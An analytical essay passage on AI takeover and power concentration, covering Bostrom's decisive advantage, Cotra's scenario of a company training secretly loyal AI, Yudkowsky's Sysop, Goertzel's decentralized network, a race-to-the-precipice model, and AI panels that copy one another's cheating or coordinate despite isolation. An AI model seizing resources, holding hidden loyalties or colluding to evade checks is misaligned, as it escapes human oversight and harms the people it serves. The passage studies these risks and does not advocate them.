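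Bostrom thought several things might stop the holder of a decisive advantage from creating a singleton. The holder may be uncertain of success, unwilling to accept the downsides, or satisfied with what it already has. A group of people planning to seize power also has to worry that a smaller group inside it will take over. He argued many of these restraints might not apply to an AI.

Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their wealth would help. An AI that valued each additional unit of resources equally would accept as soon as the odds were slightly better than even. Its copies might also share its goals and have no reason to betray one another. This is a good argument about an AI with that kind of goal, but it doesn't show that training produces such goals, and copies in different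 situations could still come into conflict.

A project that people run depends more on other people's consent. A company needs its employees to keep working, its customers to keep paying, and a government to let it use land and electricity. Each can stop cooperating if the company's intentions become clear. The company depends on them less as AI becomes able to do more of the work.

### A company more powerful than a state

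In June 2026, Cotra argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* that this dependence could reverse. As AI makes attacks cheaper and faster, people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves. Developers already use it to find and fix security flaws before attackers exploit them, and police and armed forces may eventually need it against AI-run fraud, drones and military operations. If all the best systems come from one company, everyone has to rely on that company for protection, including from its own AI.

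Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in recent years. She expects a lead of a few months to mean a much larger difference in capability once AI greatly speeds up research. She thinks there is a good chance that a company slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

The company could then gain power in two ways. It could train the system to be secretly loyal to the company or its chief executive, then sell it to the government. Cotra compares the result to a government run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military. Selling to the government seems much faster, because the state would supply the factories and weapons and willingly give the AI access to them.

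Regulators could try to keep several companies at the same level, but Cotra thinks this would be hard to arrange. It would also leave each company less time to make its AI safe, since none could afford to slow down. She prefers two other remedies:

- Companies must offer any model they use internally for sale to anyone outside.
- Companies must train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for anyone to train in a secret loyalty.

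Both rules need an independent party to check compliance. The sales rule would stop a company from keeping a secret lead and would let rivals use the best model in their own research. But it would not equalize computing power, and it would put dangerous abilities on the market sooner. A company could also technically comply while charging a very high price. The loyalty rule would still be useful if one company got far ahead, but it works only if inspectors can detect loyalties the company has tried to hide. Another reader suggested preventing AI from reaching the level of human researchers, which would avoid these tradeoffs but require much stronger control over development.

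The main objection is that governments would step in first. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, considered partial or full nationalization much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch might decide which models companies could release and even what values those models were trained to have. This is plausible because governments control the police, the courts and the electricity supply, all of which a company would depend on early in a takeoff.

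A government can step in only if it notices what is happening in time, which is harder if the company keeps its best models secret and the takeoff lasts weeks. Nationalization would change who held the lead without making the lead smaller. Linch acknowledged that nationalization also has its own problems of safety and concentrated power. A government that took over the leading project would already have an army, so it could more easily turn a lead in capability into a decisive strategic advantage.

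## How many systems to build: models of races and experiments with many agents

If the first self-improving AI outgrows everything else, its goals decide the outcome, and a second AI adds little. If several systems grow at a similar pace, each could help stop another from doing harm. Which of these happens depends largely on how fast capability grows. Suppose four rivals are each three months behind the leader. If capability doubles every month, the four together have only half the leader's capability. If it doubles every six months, any two of them together have more capability than the leader. Adding capabilities this way overstates the rivals' strength, because several weaker minds often can't do what one better mind can.

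### One AI in charge of everything

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to win. He thought that if it were friendly, it would probably become a "Sysop", a single AI that acts as an operating system for the whole solar system. People could stay on Earth or move into a digital world with an equal share of the solar system's resources. They could do almost anything they liked with their share, but the Sysop would refuse if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house.

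The alternative was a world of many independent communities, each with its own superintelligence and definition of friendliness. Yudkowsky saw a serious problem whether attack or defense turned out to be easier. If attack is easier, someone will eventually create an aggressive superintelligence that destroys every community without strong enough defenses. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If defense is easier, the rulers of a closed community could create conscious beings and torture them, and nobody outside could intervene.

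In May 2001, Samantha Atkins pointed out that many people on the mailing lists, herself included, disliked the idea of a Sysop. Yudkowsky replied that the first AI to pass the human level would have nearly absolute physical power within reach because it could improve itself so fast. He didn't think a deliberate slowdown would help much, because even if all the friendly AIs agreed to slow down, someone would sooner or later build an unfriendly one that refused. He thought people fear concentrated power because evolution gave humans a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI without that tendency could hold such power safely.

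That last step is weak, because an AI could seek control without an evolved love of power. Control is useful for almost any goal. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AIs will probably try to acquire resources and protect their goals from change. Some critics object even to a Sysop that works perfectly, because they think people should decide their own future.

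Yudkowsky presented the Sysop as a prediction of what a friendly AI would choose, not as a decision for its programmers. He wrote that if no single entity can be trusted with power, a friendly AI would recognize this and set up many independent civilizations. This answers the objection only if the AI's judgment is sound. An AI with slightly wrong goals might also be wrong about whether to trust itself, and by then no other AI would be strong enough to correct it.

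### Whether many minds are safer than one

The 2004 exchange on SL4 concerned a smaller version of the same choice. Waser proposed a vote among friendly AIs, and Yudkowsky argued against it that making a system moral is equally hard for one mind or many. He gave an example from a letter he had sent a year earlier to the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. If an AI that values only paperclips and another that values only staples are about equally powerful, they may divide the solar system between them to avoid a costly fight. Both do better if they also divide whatever people are using. For people, the result is much the same as if a single AI wanted both paperclips and staples.

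Yudkowsky thought people expect a fairer result because humans evolved a sense of fairness that negotiation can bring out. Two AIs that only calculate what serves their goals have no such sense. He added that any threat strong enough to make two AIs respect people should work equally well on one.

The argument is convincing if none of the AIs cares about people, but much less so if some do, because an AI that values people can bargain for them or warn them about the others. Waser was considering this mixed case, since he assumed that all four AIs were basically friendly and one had gone wrong. He later became even more optimistic, arguing in 2008, according to Goertzel and Pitt, that friendly AI is essentially inevitable because greater intelligence brings greater cooperation. But the paperclip and staple AIs cooperate well with each other while people lose everything, so cooperation among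 AIs does not guarantee that they will be friendly to people.

Yudkowsky had a better objection to Goertzel's idea of scattering many imperfect AIs far apart. He wrote that copying an inadequate AI a million times would not help, because the copies would tend to fail together. He compared the plan to hiding a lottery ticket under a hat and lifting the hat 20 times. Because the ticket is the same each time, it would be a mistake to treat each look as a separate 20% chance of revealing a winning ticket and calculate a 99% chance of winning.

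### An illustration with five systems

Suppose there are five AIs, each safe with probability 0.9. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much the danger depends on what the systems have in common and on how much harm one of them can do alone.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The systems fail independently, and one unsafe system is enough for a disaster | 41% |
| The systems fail independently, and a disaster requires an unsafe majority | 0.9% |
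| All five are copies of one design | 10%, as for one system |

The first figure, 1 − 0.9^5, is the chance that at least one of the five systems is unsafe. It applies if a single AI could, for example, release an unstoppable pathogen. Each additional system then raises the risk, which reaches 65% with ten systems. The second figure is the chance that at least three of the five are unsafe. It applies if the safe systems can detect and contain the others.

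Real systems probably fall between fully independent and identical. Suppose half of each system's 10% risk comes from one flaw that all five would share, such as a mistake in a training method that every developer uses. The chance of an unsafe majority then rises from 0.9% to about 5.1%. Even with a hundred systems, it would be at least 5%, because the shared flaw would affect all of them. With three fully independent systems, it would be only 2.8%.

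The independence of the systems therefore matters more than their number. It is also harder to achieve, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text, use similar methods and hire one another's staff. A plan that relies on several AIs to check one another has to include a reason to expect them to make different mistakes.

### Goertzel's case for a network

Goertzel has long argued for open development of AGI. In a 2015 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he suggested that open-source work would make it more likely that several AGIs emerge in different places and have to coordinate. He guessed that this would prevent disasters better than a single project, but considered the question unsettled.

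Some of Goertzel and Pitt's reasons for favoring open AGI development have more to do with people than with AI. They distrust small groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, and they expect outsiders to find more mistakes in code that anyone can read. A secret project can also go wrong if a member defects, an outside group seizes it, or its leaders become corrupt. They acknowledge that terrorists could copy open code, but say that terrorist groups have rarely had the skills to use the dangerous knowledge already available. This would be less reassuring once AGI existed, because an AGI could supply the missing skills.

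More recently, Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, argued that decentralization is not automatically safe. He made its safety depend on seven questions:

- Does AGI need giant computers that governments can find and monitor?
- Can people tell what an AI is doing and whether it has changed its own code?
- Does self-improvement speed up gradually or suddenly?
- Can someone take a copy of the AI and run it alone?
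- Does a large network keep improving faster than a small group that breaks away?
- Is an early lead more useful for attack or for defense?
- Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent?

Goertzel's own answer is Hyperon, a successor to his earlier designs that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. He wants it to run on many ordinary computers connected by a blockchain, with no central owner. Someone who copied the code would not get the network's shared knowledge, its many cooperating agents or its records of which agents are trustworthy, so he expects the copy to fall further behind over time.

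He also acknowledges that this could fail. A small group might be able to create a devastating bioweapon with an AI only a tenth as capable as the network. A government might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and the richest participants might take control of the network's governance. He doesn't claim to know how fast a takeoff would be, but hopes people could follow each improvement because Hyperon's reasoning is easier to inspect than a language model's.

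The five-system example implies another weakness, because the shared knowledge that keeps copies from catching up also makes the agents less independent. If they all rely on one constantly updated picture of the world, an error in it can mislead them all. Spreading a system across thousands of owners makes it harder for one person to seize, but it doesn't necessarily make the agents' judgments independent.

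Goertzel hasn't always wanted to spread power widely. In 2012 he suggested that an "AGI Nanny" could temporarily protect humanity from dangerous technologies while more advanced AGI emerged at a measured pace. This resembles a Sysop with a limited term, and people would need a way to make sure the term ended.

### Groups, coalitions and competition

A group of AIs can coordinate well enough to be reasonably compared with a single mind. Suppose a company could get the same research from one very capable AI or from a thousand less capable ones working together. The thousand would have to exchange messages, which people could read if the agents used ordinary language. People could also limit how much the agents exchanged. And if the agents had somewhat different aims, the group might pursue any one aim less single-mindedly.

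A group of agents could be harder to correct than a single system. When a team does badly, its trainers may not know which agent caused the problem. An agent that tries a better method may disrupt the others at first, and if the team's score drops, training will discourage the agent from trying again. The group could also change its working rules much faster than anyone could retrain it. Whether one system or a thousand would be safer probably depends more on how the company trained them than on how many there are.

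The main appeal of having many AIs is that people can study what went wrong with one and build the next one better, which is how engineers have solved most hard problems. If the first AGI takes over, its makers have only one chance to get its goals right.

Several AIs could also form a coalition to restrain a leader, as European states repeatedly did against the strongest power on the continent. This works only if the leader grows slowly enough for the others to notice and agree on a response.

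Even a stable balance could be bad for people. Suppose AIs can double their resources every year if they reinvest everything, but some spend a tenth of each year's gain on helping people, so their resources grow only 1.9-fold a year. If the two groups start out equal, the first has 2.8 times as much as the second after 20 years and 13 times as much after 50. The helpful AIs would end up with a small share of the resources even if nobody attacked them. They could avoid this by agreeing on limits with the others, but someone would have to enforce the agreement.

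Good computer security would make it harder for a hostile AI to sabotage its rivals and become dominant, but also harder for a friendly AI to shut down a hostile one. Better security therefore makes a world of many AIs more likely, and people would still need to make that world safe.

### What a race does to safety

The number of projects also affects how careful each one can be. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommended that every self-improving system count its own improvements. A system that normally makes 1,000 a day and suddenly makes 50,000 should stop improving itself and alert its programmers. The pause gives them time to work on its goals, but he warned that a project with a small lead could not pause for long without risking that lead.

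He estimated that, in ordinary circumstances, making an AI friendly would take at most about a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the work. This would change if computers became so powerful that developers could evolve an AI by brute force, because a project that skipped the safety work would then finish first. In that case, he thought, humanity might survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred".

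Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. The payoffs are as follows:

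- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe.
- It gets 1 − e if another team wins with a safe AI.
- Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

The number e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, they don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. Letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is worthwhile if s is greater than d/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most d/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is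 60%. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it can be completely safe.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster when the teams' capabilities are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

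With full information, more teams are more dangerous because the best two are usually closer together. Without information, more teams are more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning and so gives up less by taking more risk. Information also adds danger because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead must cut safety sharply to stay ahead. In this example, the danger from these close races outweighs the safety gained when a large lead lets the winner be careful.

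More teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If enmity is only 0.05 and each team knows just its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 37% to 31%. The best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, and when teams hardly mind losing, the leader uses more of that advantage for safety.

The model assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that safety always slows a team down. In a slow takeoff, a company that finished second might lose only some customers, so companies would have less reason to take large risks to finish first. Some safety work also makes a product better, since customers want an AI that follows instructions. The result about information still gives companies a reason to report their progress to auditors and governments in confidence, so that rivals don't learn how close the race is.

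### A single national or international project

A government could try to end the race by merging the competing teams. A single project would have no rivals to beat, so it could pause whenever a test went badly. It could bring the best safety researchers together and protect the system from theft. If many countries sponsored the project and shared its benefits, they would have less reason to fear one another's success.

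Bostrom considered an international AI project in *Superintelligence*. He thought it would have to be an "extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise", whose scientists might live in isolation and communicate with the world through one carefully monitored channel. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor the project and help choose its aims even if it employed just one scientist. He acknowledged that the necessary security might be almost impossible with the technology of the time.

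Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and developer of educational technology, told Goertzel that this was "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the few people who controlled the AI. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann begin with James Madison's version of the same problem, that a government must be able to control the governed and must also control itself. They prefer to look for decentralized ways to reduce the risks. Shared sponsorship would help only if the sponsors could inspect the project and stop it.

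A single project also has to prevent everyone else from building AGI. Goertzel and Pitt thought this was unrealistic, because countries that refused to join would gain a growing economic advantage and could hide their work more easily than they could hide a nuclear test. If some countries secretly broke a ban, the least careful developers might end up ahead. This objection was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because the most advanced models currently require huge data centers, which are hard to hide. More efficient software could eventually make such large data centers unnecessary.

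National projects might not make the race any safer. In the model, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 67% chance of disaster if they know one another's capabilities. If governments merge them into two national projects that regard defeat as no better than a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the chance of disaster is still 67%. Merging companies helps much more if the governments also reach an agreement with each other.

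A single international project could still build several AIs. It could pay separate groups to build different designs and have each group look for faults in the others' work. This would preserve some independence without a race to finish first, though the groups would still have the same sponsors and perhaps the same blind spots. Cotra proposes rules for how companies sell and train their models, to limit concentrated power without merging the companies.

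### When AIs influence one another

A vote gives less protection when the voters influence one another. Suppose a panel of five agents judges a piece of work. If each agent independently cheats 2% of the time, a majority cheats in fewer than one case in 10,000. Now suppose each agent is still 2% likely to start cheating independently, but all five can see one another, and once any of them cheats, each of the others follows with probability 0.5. A majority then cheats about 7% of the time.

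Waser wanted close contact between the AIs so that the sound ones could correct the mistaken one, but contact can also spread the mistake. A panel would probably work better if its members judged the evidence separately before learning how the others voted. Keeping them apart may be difficult, however, as METR found that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated with one another.

Even agents that don't copy bad behavior may fail to stop it. People in groups often ignore a problem because they expect someone else to deal with it, and teams of AIs might do the same. Putting one agent in charge of safety would make clear whose job it is to check, but the group would then depend more on that agent, which brings back some of the risk of having only one AI.

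Several agents can also do harm together when each one serves its own user well. If ten boat owners share a fishery, each keeps all the profit from an extra catch but bears only part of the later loss from having fewer fish. An agent that serves one owner therefore has a reason to overfish, while an agent that serves all ten can take the whole loss into account.

The example fits Yudkowsky's view that a single coordinator can prevent harmful competition. But it assumes that the shared agent wants to serve everyone, and the hard part of the Sysop proposal is making sure that an extremely powerful AI has that goal. Separate agents might also do much better if they could make binding agreements, as people who share fisheries often do.

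Self-improvement would make checking harder still. In a group of self-improving AIs, the one responsible for safety would have to keep up with the others. If it fell far behind, it might not understand the changes it was supposed to check.
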